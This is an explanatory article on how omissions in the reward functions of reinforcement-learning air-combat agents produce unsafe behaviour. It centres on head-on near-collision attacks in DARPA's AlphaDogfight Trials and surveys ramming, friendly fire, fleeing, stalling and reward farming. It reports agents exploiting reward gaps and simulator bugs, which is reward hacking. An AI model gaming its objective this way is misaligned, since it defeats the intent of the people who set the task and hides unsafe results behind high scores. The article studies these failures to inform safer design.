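# Gaps in reward functions that make simulated combat agents behave unsafely

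## How a simulated combat agent is trained and what a gap in its reward is

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, a scoring rule called the reward function returns a number, and over many repetitions the program shifts towards actions that bring higher totals. A combat agent is a program trained this way to fly a fighter aircraft or drone against an opponent, usually in simulation. The reward function is its only measure of good and bad. If the function counts hits on the opponent but leaves out mid-air collisions, training gives the agent no reason to avoid a collision, even if the danger would be obvious to a pilot.

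Reinforcement learning for air combat is a young field. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Combat* (Pierron and Lahire, 2026) found 3 titles on Google Scholar from 2017 that named both subjects, and 48 from 2023. The field's best-known event is the AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, concluded in August 2020. The winning agent beat an F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulation. According to the Center for Public Integrity's *machine beats man in air combat simulations*, its head-on attacks sometimes came within 100 feet of a collision, while training rules for human pilots require at least 500 feet.

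### One dogfight, step by step

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2022) describes the agent that Lockheed Martin entered in the trials, where it came second. Two simulated F-16s start in the same airspace. The simulator gives the agent an observation 50 times per simulated second. Each observation contains the agent's own position, velocity, attitude, fuel and health, and the opponent's position, attitude and health, all without sensor noise. The agent returns an action, which is four numbers that set the aileron, elevator, rudder and throttle. The policy is the learned mapping from observation to action, and here it consists of neural networks.

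Nobody fires a simulated bullet. The simulator takes health from the opponent whenever it lies in the agent's weapons engagement zone, a cone two degrees wide that reaches from 500 to 3,000 feet ahead of the nose. At a distance of $d$ feet the damage per second is

$$D = \frac{3000 - d}{2500}.$$

Damage therefore climbs from nothing at 3,000 feet to its maximum at 500 feet, and inside 500 feet it drops to zero.

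One fight is an episode, and the events that end it are terminal events. Here the episode ends after 300 seconds or when either aircraft reaches zero health, through gun damage or by sinking below the hard deck (a minimum altitude of 1,000 feet), but a collision is not a terminal event.

The agent does not maximise the reward of the moment. It maximises the expected value of the discounted return, the sum of all rewards in the episode with later ones marked down:

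$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t} r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the last step, and $\gamma$, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. The algorithm that Pope and colleagues used also adds a bonus for varied actions, which helps the agent explore. They set $\gamma$ to 0.99. At fifty steps a second, a reward one second away keeps about 60 per cent of its value, and a reward ten seconds away keeps less than 1 per cent. So even a penalty that the designers included has almost no influence on the agent's actions ten seconds before it applies.

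### Shaped rewards and self-play

An untrained agent moves its controls more or less at random, so it rarely scores in a dogfight. Even ignoring distance, a nose pointing in a random direction lies within one degree of the opponent only about once in 13,000 tries. Pope and colleagues point out that an agent may never receive any reward and so never learn the task. Scoring only the result makes learning harder still, because a single number must then account for thousands of decisions. *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* (2026) gives 1,000 points for a victory and deducts 1,000 for a defeat, but does not rely on those scores alone. It cites one team that succeeded using only kill results, and warns that such training often explores very poorly and becomes unstable.

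Designers usually rely on reward shaping, which adds frequent small rewards to guide learning before the agent can earn the real score. Lockheed Martin's agent has three policies that work the controls and a fourth that chooses among them ten times a second. Two of the three, which Pope and colleagues call shooters, learn from a sum of four terms. One is a penalty that grows with the angle between the nose and the opponent. The others reward holding the opponent in gun range, penalise sitting in the opponent's sights and penalise flying too low. The contest gave no points for pointing roughly the right way, so the angle penalty serves only to guide learning. *Temporal Action Representation Learning for Tactical Resource Control and Subsequent Maneuver Generation* (2026) also combines dense shaping with a sparse reward for eliminating the opponent to train an F-16 with missiles, a gun and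 countermeasures.

The contest's organisers at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, DeMay, White and colleagues (2022), warn in *AlphaDogfight Trials* that reward shaping tends to encourage behaviours that are "often unintended or not in the spirit of the game". They add that it limits how good a policy the agent can find, because the developer has already prescribed part of the solution. For example, suppose a designer rewards the agent for every foot it closes on the opponent but doesn't penalise it when the distance grows. The agent can then collect more reward by repeatedly closing and backing off than by finishing the fight.

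Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out which additions are safe. A designer assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, to every state $s$ of the fight, and pays only the discounted difference between one state and the next, $s'$:

$$F = \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The intermediate values of the potential cancel over an episode. If the potential is zero at the end, the total added reward depends only on where the episode began, so no route earns more of it than another and the best policy does not change. Any other kind of added reward may change the best policy unless the designer can assume more about the task. *Intent-Context Synergy Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous UAV Decision-Making in Air Combat* (2026) uses a simple form of this idea, rewarding its agent for each step towards the destination and penalising it at the same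 rate for each step away.

The theorem guarantees only that the best policy under the original reward remains the best after shaping. If the original reward doesn't account for collisions, the shaped reward has the same gap.

Agents also need opponents, which self-play supplies. DeMay and colleagues describe the organisers' own training system, in which the newest agent fights frozen copies of its predecessors and meets the stronger copies more often. Each time the newest agent wins often enough, a copy of it joins the pool. The organisers combined this with curriculum learning, which starts from an easier task and moves by stages to the real one, and they say that a good curriculum can make shaping unnecessary. That would remove the side effects of shaping, but it would not add anything the score omits. Self-play may even hide a gap in the reward, since the frozen copies learned from the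 same reward and have no more incentive than the newest agent to keep their distance.

### Four ways to leave an outcome out

A specification gap is an outcome the designers care about that the reward function omits or weights too lightly. Combat simulations can have four kinds of gap, which need different fixes.

The simulator may be unable to produce the outcome that the reward should penalize. In *Fighter Jet Navigation and Combat using Deep Reinforcement Learning with Explainable AI* (2025), the simulator cancels any move that would take the jet out of the area and leaves it where it was. A penalty for leaving could therefore never apply, and the agent gets no practice in turning back before the edge, although nothing would stop the jet there in real airspace. A designer who cares about the boundary has to change the simulator before changing the reward can help. The AlphaDogfight rules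 may have had the same fault for collisions. The terminal events that Pope and colleagues list suggest that two F-16s could meet at one point without consequence.

In other cases, the simulator produces the outcome but the reward does not account for it. *An Imitative Reinforcement Learning Framework for Pursuit-Lock-Launch Missions* (2024) trains an unmanned aircraft to chase an opponent, lock on and launch a missile. In its simulator, one aircraft can bring down another by ramming. The designers anticipated this and gave the success reward only for a missile hit. However, the terms for distance, lock and success do not penalize the agent for its own loss in the crash, and the distance term, which is $-10^{-4}$ times the separation, is highest when the aircraft touch. Among these terms, only the missile reward the agent forgoes discourages ramming, and it does so weakly when a hit is unlikely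 anyway.

A reward function can also penalise an unsafe outcome too lightly. *Reinforcement Learning Based Self-play and State Stacking Techniques for Noisy Air Combat* (2023) gives a reward of −1 for a crash between the two aircraft, which it defines as a separation under 10 metres. At slightly longer range, the reward also approaches −1 at every step in which the enemy is directly behind the agent. The penalty for a collision is therefore about the same as for one such step, so an agent that risks a crash to escape a long pursuit may receive a higher total reward than one that does not.

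The last version lies in how the episode ends. *Homotopy Based Reinforcement Learning with Maximum Entropy for Autonomous Air Combat* (2021) charges each aircraft a small punishment per step until the game is over, to encourage a quick win, and sets a separate one-off value for an aircraft that the opponent kills or that overloads itself. Call the step punishment $p$. An agent that can survive $n$ more steps but cannot win will pay

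$$p \, \frac{1 - \gamma^{n}}{1 - \gamma},$$

which approaches $100p$ when $\gamma$ is 0.99. If death costs less than that sum, the best-scoring move is to die at once. Whether this happens depends on the numbers the designer picks; the structure only makes it possible. *Reinforcement learning reward function in unmanned aerial vehicle control tasks* (2022) sets such an exit price explicitly. A drone that flies out of the permitted area loses 100 points and the episode ends. One of its scenarios has a more manoeuvrable aircraft hunting the drone, and there leaving the area would be a bargain if interception cost more than 100.

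### Faults that look like gaps

An agent can behave badly even when its reward has no gap, because a programming error can make the code compute something other than the rule the designers intended. The formulas that Pope and colleagues print show how small such an error can be. Their term for being in the opponent's sights has one minus sign in front and another inside a factor, so read literally, it rewards the agent for taking hits. They describe the term as a penalty, and the agent's results leave little doubt that the code was correct. If the code had contained this error, comparing it with the intended rule would have exposed it. That comparison would not expose a gap, because with a gap, the intended rule is itself incomplete.

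A reward function can also compensate for bad physics in the simulator. *Intercepting Unauthorized Aerial Robots in Controlled Airspace Using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) deducts 2,000 points from a pursuing drone and ends the episode if it drops below 2,000 feet. The stated purpose is to keep the drone away from ground contact, where the flight model produces errors, though the penalty looks like a safety rule about altitude. Without it, an agent might learn manoeuvres that work only because the simulated aircraft moves in ways a real one cannot.

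Poor learning is the easiest of these to mistake for a gap. The Center for Public Integrity reported that early AlphaDogfight agents repeatedly flew into the ground, and that one of the four finalists still crashed three times on the last day. The contest rules already penalised this, since an aircraft below the hard deck loses. The agents had not learned well enough, and they improved as the contest went on. More training tends to fix poor learning, but it can worsen behaviour caused by a gap, because a more capable agent is better at finding behaviour that the reward doesn't penalise.

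Training artefacts are behaviours that come from how the agent was trained and not from what the real task requires. Colonel Dan Javorsek, who ran the DARPA programme, said in The Next Web's *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight* (2020) that the agents might have been "latching onto some weird digital artifact" that gave them an advantage. Lockheed Martin's team thinks it found a training artefact in its own agent. Fights often ended soon after the first hit, so the team multiplied both aircraft's health by ten when training the shooters, to collect more experience of gun range. In the final, the agent broke off its attacks inside about 800 feet and manoeuvred for the next pass while its opponent kept shooting. Pope and colleagues suspect this came from the tenfold health, which made patience an advantage in training but not in the contest. They also say the agent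 gave away near victories because they left the opponent's health out of both its observations and its reward.

The published reward suggests another explanation, which may be as important. Its bonus for a gun attack fades below 1,000 feet, and less than 2 per cent of it remains at 800 feet, although the contest's damage formula still gives 0.88 per second there, close to the maximum. The penalty for being in the opponent's sights stays at nearly full strength down to about 500 feet. At 800 feet, the agent could therefore lose reward by being in the opponent's sights but gain almost none by shooting. Under either explanation, the agent kept a greater distance for reasons unrelated to collisions, so an observer who took this for caution would have been wrong.

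### When a gap does harm

A gap in the reward does harm only if the best-scoring behaviour involves the omitted outcome. *BVR Sim* (2026), an open simulator for combat beyond visual range, lists reward components for closing geometry, altitude, missile launches, evasion, survival and more, but none specifically for a collision between aircraft. That omission may never matter when agents fight with missiles from far away, but it might if the same agents were in a gun fight, where damage peaks at 500 feet. Users can also switch off any component by setting its weight to zero, so changing one number can create a harmful gap in a previously harmless reward.

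Designers can also discover a gap during training. *An Aircraft Upset Recovery System with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains an agent to bring an aircraft back to level flight. Its original reward scored only errors in two flight angles, so it did not penalize a hard push on the stick, which can be part of a quick recovery. The designers then added penalties for abrupt commands. Finally, they ended the episode whenever the load fell below −2g, because such forces can be lethal.

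Reward hacking is when an agent scores highly on the reward as written while failing to do what its designers intended. A gap is a flaw in the reward itself, and it can exist for a long time without any agent exploiting it. Lockheed Martin's three control policies show the difference. They trained in the same simulator, and none of their rewards had a term for collisions. One policy was rewarded for staying behind the opponent's tail, and it learned to chase from behind. For the two shooters, the designers replaced that term with the angle penalty, which is the same whichever side the agent approaches from. Pope and colleagues report that both learned to attack from every direction, including head-on.

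## The AlphaDogfight Trials and their head-on gun attacks

Heron Systems, a company of about thirty people, built Falco, the agent that beat Lockheed Martin's in the final of the AlphaDogfight Trials. Falco also attacked head-on, and it kept its gun on the opponent until the two aircraft were much closer. Its head-on attacks won the contest but broke two safety rules that American fighter pilots follow in training and that the simulation did not include.

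### Three days in August 2020

DARPA ran the trials to prepare for Air Combat Evolution, a larger programme that was to end with live flights of full-size aircraft. DeMay and colleagues list eight teams, including a university research institute, several small companies and Lockheed Martin. On the first day of the final, the teams fought the organisers' agents, and on the second they fought one another. The best four then met in a knockout with 20 fights per match. Falco beat the agent from Aurora Flight Sciences 17–2 and Lockheed Martin's 16–4. The Center for Public Integrity counted 213 kills and 16 deaths for Falco against other agents.

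Its last opponent was an F-16 instructor with more than 2,000 hours in the aircraft, whom DARPA identified only by his call sign, Banger. He wore a virtual-reality headset, used replica controls and lost 5–0 without firing a shot. Johns Hopkins APL, which hosted the event, and DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) both give that score, so the 15–0 in Scharre's later commentary, *AI's Inhuman Advantage* (2023), is probably a mistake.

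Falco won most of these fights with quick kills at the merge, the moment when the two aircraft first meet and pass. "That initial turn is where I lose a lot of life," Banger said, according to The Next Web. In the fifth fight, he manoeuvred hard to avoid the early exchanges and took the combat down towards the hard deck, and he lasted longer but still lost.

Lockheed Martin's agent fought the same way as Falco. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air-to-Air Combat* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper on that agent, reports that four agents won matches against an instructor pilot. Lockheed Martin's also won 5–0, taking aggressive shots from head-on and from the side.

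### Rules the simulation left out

The contest penalised an aircraft for sinking below the hard deck, and a fight that reached the time limit was a draw. Pilots in training fly under further limits, and Aviation Week's *DARPA*, an article on the final, names two that the simulation did not include. One is the separation bubble, which keeps aircraft at least 500 feet apart. The other restricts gun attacks to angles of up to 135 degrees, measured from the opponent's tail, so a shot from directly behind is at 0 degrees and a head-on shot is at 180. Colonel Javorsek, who ran the programme, told the magazine that both aircraft "were violating routinely" these limits. A penalty for collisions or close passes would have addressed only the first limit, because an agent could attack head-on, pass 600 feet away and still break the limit on angle.

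Neither the organisers nor Lockheed Martin's team say in their papers whether the simulator registered mid-air collisions. The best evidence is indirect and comes from Pope and colleagues' tests of thirteen versions of their agent against three opponents. In total, 954 of the 984 defeats were by gun and the other 30 were by hard deck. The team therefore recorded no defeat by collision, even though one of the opponents was a policy that specialised in aggressive attacks from the front and side. This is what one would expect if two F-16s could fly through each other in the simulator, but it doesn't settle the matter, because a collision might have destroyed both aircraft and counted as a draw.

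The simulator also gave each agent a score that favoured quick kills, even if the agent was badly damaged in the process. Pope and colleagues define it as the damage to the opponent averaged over the full 300 seconds, or zero if the agent itself died. If damage keeps counting after it is dealt, as their description suggests, a kill after 10 seconds is worth about 0.97 and a kill after 150 seconds only 0.5. Damage to the agent doesn't lower its score unless it is fatal, so a win with 1 per cent of health remaining scores the same as a win without a scratch, as long as the kills come equally early. Teams were free to train on other rewards, and Lockheed Martin's did, but this was the organisers' own measure of a good fight, and it did not take separation between the aircraft into account.

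### The arithmetic of a head-on pass

The damage formula explains much of why an agent would attack head-on and press the attack so far. The calculations below are based on the published rules, not on measurements from the contest.

Suppose two aircraft fly straight at each other and the distance between them shrinks by $c$ feet per second. One of them keeps the other in its weapons engagement zone all the way from 3,000 feet to 500. At distance $d$ it deals $(3000-d)/2500$ of damage per second, and it spends $1/c$ seconds on each foot, so the whole pass deals

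$$\int_{500}^{3000} \frac{3000-d}{2500}\cdot\frac{1}{c}\;\mathrm{d}d = \frac{1250}{c}.$$

Both aircraft start with a health of 1. The Next Web reports that Banger flew at over 500 miles an hour, and two aircraft flying head-on at about that speed close at roughly 1,500 feet per second. At that rate, one pass removes five-sixths of the opponent's health ($1250/1500 = 0.83$) in 1.7 seconds. The pass ends with the aircraft 500 feet apart, a third of a second from impact.

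At a closing speed of 1,250 feet per second or less, a single head-on pass is enough to destroy the opponent. The episode then ends with the aircraft still at least 500 feet apart, so the simulation never covers the winner's flight toward the wreckage ahead.

The incentive is stronger because the opponent is shooting too. If both aim equally well, the one that breaks off first deals less damage than it takes. Lockheed Martin's agent tended to break off at about 800 feet. At a closing speed of 1,250 feet per second, it would deal 0.77 damage by then, while an opponent that kept firing until 500 feet would deal the full 1 and survive with 0.23 health. Pope and colleagues saw something close to this in the final. Their agent landed 7 per cent more shots than Falco, but each did less damage because it was fired from farther away. Their agent was usually shot down in the first exchange, and Falco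 usually came out with very little health left.

The Center for Public Integrity compared these fights to a game of chicken. In the real game, fear of a crash limits how long either driver will stay on course. The AlphaDogfight Trials gave the agents a reason to stay on course and, as far as the published rules show, did not penalize them for colliding.

Keeping 500 feet apart would have removed nearly all the benefit of attacking head-on. The zone extends one degree to either side of the nose, which is less than nine feet at a range of 500 feet. An agent that holds its opponent in the zone during a head-on pass is therefore flying almost straight at it, and has to stop shooting and turn to miss by a safe distance. The table shows the result of each choice at a closing speed of 1,500 feet per second. It generously assumes that the agent immediately enters a 9 g turn, the hardest that Banger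 pulled, while the opponent flies straight.

| Agent stops shooting and turns at | Damage dealt by then | Time left before the aircraft meet | Sideways distance gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 feet | 0.83 | 0.33 s | 16 feet |
| 800 feet | 0.65 | 0.53 s | 41 feet |
| 1,250 feet | 0.41 | 0.83 s | 101 feet |
| 2,000 feet | 0.13 | 1.33 s | 258 feet |
| 2,800 feet | 0.005 | 1.87 s | 505 feet |

If only the agent turned, it would have to turn away 200 feet after entering gun range to clear the separation bubble, having done almost no damage. If both aircraft turned in opposite directions, turning at 2,000 feet would be early enough, but the attack would still be worth only 0.13. Actual passes were less regular than this, partly because an aircraft's nose does not point exactly where the aircraft is going. Even so, under the contest's damage formula, an agent could hardly make a head-on attack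 worthwhile while respecting the bubble.

### How Falco came to attack head-on

Heron Systems does not appear to have published its reward function. The fullest description comes from its vice president, Brett Darcey, in Overt Defense's *Exclusive Interview* (2020). He calls the reward very simple and says it was based on Falco's distance to the target and the angle between its nose and the target, with "some other things" built on those two. He gives no formula and does not mention separation. The two quantities he names do not distinguish between a head-on shot and a shot from behind, and neither does the angle penalty in Lockheed Martin's shooters.

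Falco learned by fighting in a league, a pool of agents that train against one another. Heron's lead developer, Benjamin Bell, told Aviation Week that the league held 102 agents with different rewards, neural networks and ways of controlling the aircraft. Falco gained the equivalent of about thirty years of flying experience in about five weeks.

According to Darcey, nobody told the agents to shoot at the merge. His team thinks the agents became so good at conventional dogfighting that they could rarely get a steady shot at one another, and more and more of their fights ended in draws. Some agents then found that they could open with a head-on shot and keep creating chances for another. Those agents won more, and Heron picked its entry from the winners.

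Darcey reconstructed this account after the event and says so. If it is right, training gave the agents no reason to avoid close passes, and the team then chose among the trained agents by win rate, which took no account of close passes either. Even if a few of the 102 agents had happened to keep their distance, selecting by win rate would have worked against them.

A head-on attack also takes skill, because it only works if the agent can hold its aim, and Heron had put precise handling first. Bell said that Falco adjusted its controls about ten times a second, while most competitors seemed to do so fifty times. In Aviation Today he explained that an agent limited in this way has to line up so that its path for the next three seconds will keep the opponent in the cone. At 1,500 feet per second, it covers 4,500 feet in that time, so Falco had to commit to the pass well before it came into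 range. He credited many of the wins over Lockheed Martin's agent to the fractions of a second when that agent's aim slipped and Falco's did not.

The third-placed team, Aurora Flight Sciences, described its task just as narrowly. *The intersection between Machine Learning & Guidance, Navigation, and Controls (GNC)* (Hussain, Gaudio and colleagues, 2021), a set of workshop slides, gives the objective of the fight as "Enemy Health = 0". The slides mention the team's handcrafted rewards but do not list them, so the rewards may have included a term for separation, although the stated objective gave no reason to include one.

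### Lockheed Martin's published reward

Lockheed Martin's team did publish its reward, which is the closest the trials come to an experiment. The table lists the reward terms used to train each of the three control policies, which Pope and colleagues call the control zone policy, the aggressive shooter and the conservative shooter.

| Term | What it does | Control zone policy | Both shooters |
|---|---|---|---|
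| Relative position | Rewards being behind the opponent with the nose on it, and penalises the reverse | Yes | No |
| Track angle | Penalises any angle between the nose and the opponent, from any side | No | Yes |
| Closure | Rewards closing in when pursuing, and penalises it when pursued | Yes | No |
| Gun attack made | Rewards having the opponent in gun range and in the sights | Yes | Yes |
| Gun attack suffered | Penalises being in the opponent's sights | Yes | Yes |
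| Hard deck | Penalises flying too low | Yes | Yes |
| Too close | Penalises coming within a minimum distance, at certain angles from the opponent's tail | Yes, in the later version | No |

The aggressive shooter earns more reward for closer shots, as in the contest's damage formula. The conservative shooter's reward has a plateau, so a long shot earns as much as a short one. Pope and colleagues designed the aggressive shooter's reward to encourage shots from the side and head-on, so the head-on attack was partly a design choice at Lockheed Martin. At Heron, by Darcey's account, it came as a surprise.

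The "too close" penalty was designed for tactics rather than safety. It discourages an aircraft from coming up too fast behind its opponent, overshooting, and ending up in front, where the opponent can shoot it. The penalty applies only within a range of angles suited to pursuit. The designers added it to the control zone policy after the first version, and neither shooter policy ever had it. As a result, no policy lost reward for nearly hitting an oncoming aircraft.

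As printed in the preprint, the formula makes this penalty grow as the aircraft move apart, which would punish the agent for keeping its distance. The text describes the opposite effect, and the formula for being in the opponent's sights also has a sign problem, so a misprint is much more likely than a fault in the code.

The designers changed several things at once, so the comparison supports but does not prove that dropping the relative position term caused the head-on attacks. They also dropped the closure term and started every training fight of the shooters with one aircraft already in the other's gun range. The control zone policy began half its fights from random positions. A policy that trains only at gun range may learn to shoot from any position, whether or not its reward favors getting behind the opponent's tail.

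The fourth policy chose among these three. In every version the team describes, its reward had no term for separation and was based mainly on gun damage given and received, usually with a penalty for pointing away from the opponent. So if a head-on pass by one of the shooters scored well, the reward favored choosing that shooter.

### The hard deck

Falco's developers solved another safety problem. Bell told Aviation Week that in the earlier trials, Heron's agents sank below the hard deck in almost half of their defensive situations. The team aimed to avoid this entirely in the final.

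Banger tested the result by taking the fifth fight down towards the deck. "Thankfully we didn't hard-deck," Bell said. Lockheed Martin's three control policies all had a penalty for flying too low, and going below the deck accounted for about 3 per cent of the 984 defeats mentioned earlier.

Flying into the ground and flying into another aircraft are both fatal to a real pilot. In the same simulator and over the same months, the same company eliminated crashes into the ground but built its winning tactic on near-collisions. The obvious difference is that the agent lost fights when it hit the ground, while passing 100 feet from its opponent did not lower its score. Each of those losses lowered the score and appeared in the results, so the developers saw the problem and had a reason to spend time on it.

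Heron has not said whether it fixed the problem by increasing the penalty, training more at low altitude or choosing different agents from the league. The comparison is therefore better evidence of what a team notices than of which remedy works. It is also limited as evidence about collisions, because an agent can usually stay above a fixed altitude without giving up its best attack, but would have had to give up that attack to stay 500 feet from an oncoming opponent.

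### Defect or useful tactic

Some people who watched the final saw the head-on attack as a flaw that the simulation had allowed, while others saw it as a discovery.

Aviation Week notes that the limits on distance and angle are training rules that would not apply in real combat, but Banger argued that years of following them had shaped his habits. He said he might not be comfortable putting his aircraft where it could hit something or taking a head-on shot, "and the AI would exploit that". By his account, Falco had an advantage because Banger was still flying by rules that no longer bound him. But he also said that in a real fight, he would love to have an autonomous aircraft beside him take the head-on shot.

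Scharre argues for the tactic at more length. He acknowledges that pilot training bans the shot because of the risk of collision, but he puts more weight on the precision it requires, which one fighter pilot called almost impossible for humans. He counts the shot among the ways machines could gain an advantage in war by fighting differently from people. He also warns that such agents are brittle and often cope badly with small changes in a game's rules.

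The debris objection is harder to dismiss because it applies in war as well as in training. The Center for Public Integrity points out that a pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may fly into the wreckage and lose his own engine. At a closing speed of 1,250 feet per second, an agent that destroys its target at 500 feet reaches the wreckage in 0.4 seconds. Each episode in the trials ended at the kill, so Falco received a full win for an attack that might have brought down both aircraft.

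Darcey raised a different problem, which concerns teamwork. He told Overt Defense that a human pilot is not going to fly those head-on passes. If Falco fought alongside a human in a two-against-two fight and expected its wingman to fly them too, he said, it "is going to have a problem". Pope and colleagues recommend their own, more cautious agent as a wingman when self-preservation is paramount. However, that agent lost, and its caution may have been an accident of training.

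Much of this disagreement is about what an aircraft is worth. A tactic that risks a collision on every pass is close to indefensible outside an emergency when a pilot is on board. If the aircraft is a cheap drone, a commander might accept losing it in exchange for an enemy fighter, and might then want an agent that takes head-on shots. But someone would have to make that decision and express it as a penalty for losing the aircraft. No published rule or reward from the trials included a penalty for collisions.

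The scores also don't prove that the tactic is sound. The omission that encouraged the head-on attack inflated its results, because a win that would have ended in a collision or a cloud of debris still counted in full. Falco also had exact data on its opponent's position and motion at all times. Justin Mock, a weapons school graduate who commentated on the final, called its aim "superhuman" but, as Aviation Today reports, cautioned that no aircraft has such information in a real fight. Because of the cone, Falco also did not have to fire a gun, and Bell told Aviation Week that the data for learning when to pull a trigger is "really sparse". Each of these simplifications makes a precise, very fast attack look better than it would be in the air.

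Training an agent like Falco twice could separate these effects. Both runs would use the same starting point and the same kind of league, but only one would count a collision as a loss for both aircraft. Comparing the head-on attacks and passing distances in the two runs would show how much of the behaviour came from the gap. None of the accounts of the trials describes such a test. They report that some passes came within 100 feet but don't give a distribution of distances, so it is unclear how often the aircraft would have physically collided.

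There is some reason to expect that an agent could manage without the head-on attack. Darcey said that when Banger or Lockheed Martin's agent declined the head-on pass, Falco could get behind them and shoot. The Next Web describes one such fight, in which Banger dropped to 13,000 feet and Falco briefly could not aim its gun at him, but seconds later got back on his tail for the kill. Darcey's account of the training suggests the opposite for fights between equals, because the head-on shot broke a stalemate between the agents. An agent that could no longer use it might go back to drawing its fights. It might also keep attacking head-on and turn away slightly earlier, since a penalty for collisions alone would not punish a pass at 100 feet and the damage formula would still reward shots from 500 feet most.

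## Other unsafe behaviours that reward gaps produce

Apart from head-on gun attacks, researchers have published very little about what combat agents do when the reward leaves something out. Pierron and Lahire compare 22 studies of reinforcement learning for flight and air combat and sort the limitations reported in them into four groups: sensing, variety of scenarios, communication and computing power. Unintended behaviour caused by the reward is not among them. Only 6 of the 22 studies have open-source code, so outsiders can rarely look for such behaviour themselves.

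This doesn't mean the agents behaved well. A team that catches an agent doing something absurd may change the reward, train again and describe only the final agent. The new penalty stays in the published reward, but readers can't tell whether the designers saw the behaviour or only expected it. Such penalties are most of the evidence for ramming and friendly fire in air combat. The first-hand reports of other behaviours come mainly from video games and simple simulations.

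### Ramming and friendly fire

A reward function encourages ramming when it keeps rewarding an agent for closing on an opponent and penalises the crash only lightly. The designers of the missile-armed aircraft described earlier guarded against ramming but do not report an agent trying it.

Drone interception comes closer to rewarding collisions outright. In *Intercepting Unauthorized Aerial Robots in Controlled Airspace Using Reinforcement Learning*, the pursuing drone earns 2,000 points for coming within a set distance of its target, whether it draws level with the target or would hit it at full speed. The simulator runs the two flight models separately, so a collision doesn't change the target's motion. The best two agents came close to the maximum score, which shows that they catch the target quickly but doesn't show how hard they would hit it. A collision may be acceptable if the interceptor's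 job is to destroy an intruder, but the paper's intended settings include places such as airports, where falling debris is also a hazard.

Reward functions for self-driving cars can have the same gap. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning Framework for Benchmarking Collision Avoidance Mechanisms in Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) discusses a common racing reward that is based on speed along the track and "does not account for the negative effect of collisions". Its simple remedy is to deduct points when the simulator detects a collision, but this does not penalize near misses.

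In flight logs, ramming would show up as kills without a shot fired, or as two aircraft lost at the same moment.

Friendly fire can arise when the reward counts destroyed aircraft without checking which side they were on, or when the penalty for hitting a friendly aircraft that crosses the line of fire is too small. *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) deducts 2 points for destroying a friendly aircraft, more than the agent receives for a kill. It deducts 5 for flying out of bounds, so that an agent that destroys two opponents and then hits the boundary still ends with a negative total. The friendly-fire penalty is smaller, so if a kill is worth more than 1 point, an agent that destroys two opponents and one friendly aircraft still ends with a positive total. An evaluation that counts kills without separating the two sides would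 miss this.

### Running away and running out the clock

If an agent loses points for being caught but not for leaving the play area, its best strategy is to leave. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) cites a hide-and-seek experiment by Baker and colleagues (2020). Simulated agents played in two teams, hiders and seekers, and could build barriers from boxes and ramps. Without a penalty for leaving the play area, the hiders learned to run away endlessly.

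Combat rewards can create the same pressure. *Intent-Context Synergy Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous UAV Decision-Making in Air Combat* penalises its aircraft for exposure to enemy detection and for staying under attack too long. The easiest way to avoid both penalties might be to fly somewhere with no enemies, but a separate penalty for leaving the mission airspace makes that less attractive. A cluster of episodes that end at the boundary, especially soon after the opponent gains the advantage, is a sign that the agent is fleeing.

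If a draw scores better than a likely defeat, an agent can also gain by stalling until the time limit ends the episode. A rising number of draws is weak evidence of stalling, because evenly matched agents also draw. Brett Darcey of Heron Systems attributed the draws in Falco's training league to evenly matched agents. The evidence is stronger if the agent survives to the time limit without ever trying to reach a firing position.

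Pan and colleagues saw an aircraft do something very similar in Riverraid, an Atari game in which the player flies over a river and shoots enemies. They rewarded the plane for surviving as long as possible with as little shooting as possible, which they called a "pacifist run". Most of the results were harmless. Agents with larger networks flew better, survived longer and earned more points in the ordinary game because they passed more checkpoints. But some agents found a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level while the simulator kept running, so they continued to collect reward without moving. Anyone who looked only at survival time would have thought these agents were excellent.

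### Simulator flaws

The Riverraid bug is also a simulator flaw, and such flaws can mislead an agent even if the reward includes everything the designers care about.

A very large jump in performance can be a sign that an agent is exploiting a flaw in its simulator. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, mention a simulated runner called Half-Cheetah, which learned to cartwheel and outdid earlier agents by so much that it broke the simulator. Flight simulators probably have similar flaws at extreme speeds, angles and spin rates. *Reinforcement learning reward function in unmanned aerial vehicle control tasks* ends the episode and deducts 100 points when its drone turns faster than 20 radians (about three full turns) per second. Whatever the reason for that limit, it keeps the agent away from motion that a simple flight model is unlikely to simulate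 accurately. Flying the agent in a second simulator with different physics would help show whether a surprising manoeuvre is physically realistic.

### Farming a reward without finishing the task

Some rewards can be collected repeatedly, but only until the agent finishes the task. The best-known case, which Skalse and colleagues also cite, is a boat in a racing game that spun in circles to collect power-ups and never followed the track. An older case matches the closing-and-backing-off example given earlier. In 1998, researchers at the Niels Bohr Institute rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, so it rode around its starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

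In air combat, a reward for holding a good position can lead an agent to prolong the fight instead of ending it. *Reinforcement Learning Based Self-play and State Stacking Techniques* gives up to 1 point for every step the agent spends behind the enemy at close range and has no term for shooting the enemy down, so the agent does best by following its opponent for as long as it can. The designers wanted this, since they define the aim as getting behind the opponent and staying there. The same behaviour would be a failure if someone reused the reward for an agent that was supposed to end the fight.

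Signs of reward farming include a score that rises while the number of completed tasks stays flat or falls, and flight paths that repeat the same loop.

### More capable agents can make a gap worse

In early 2022, Pan and colleagues tested whether better agents avoid the worst behaviour when a reward has a gap. Skalse and colleagues believed this was the first peer-reviewed work specifically on reward hacking.

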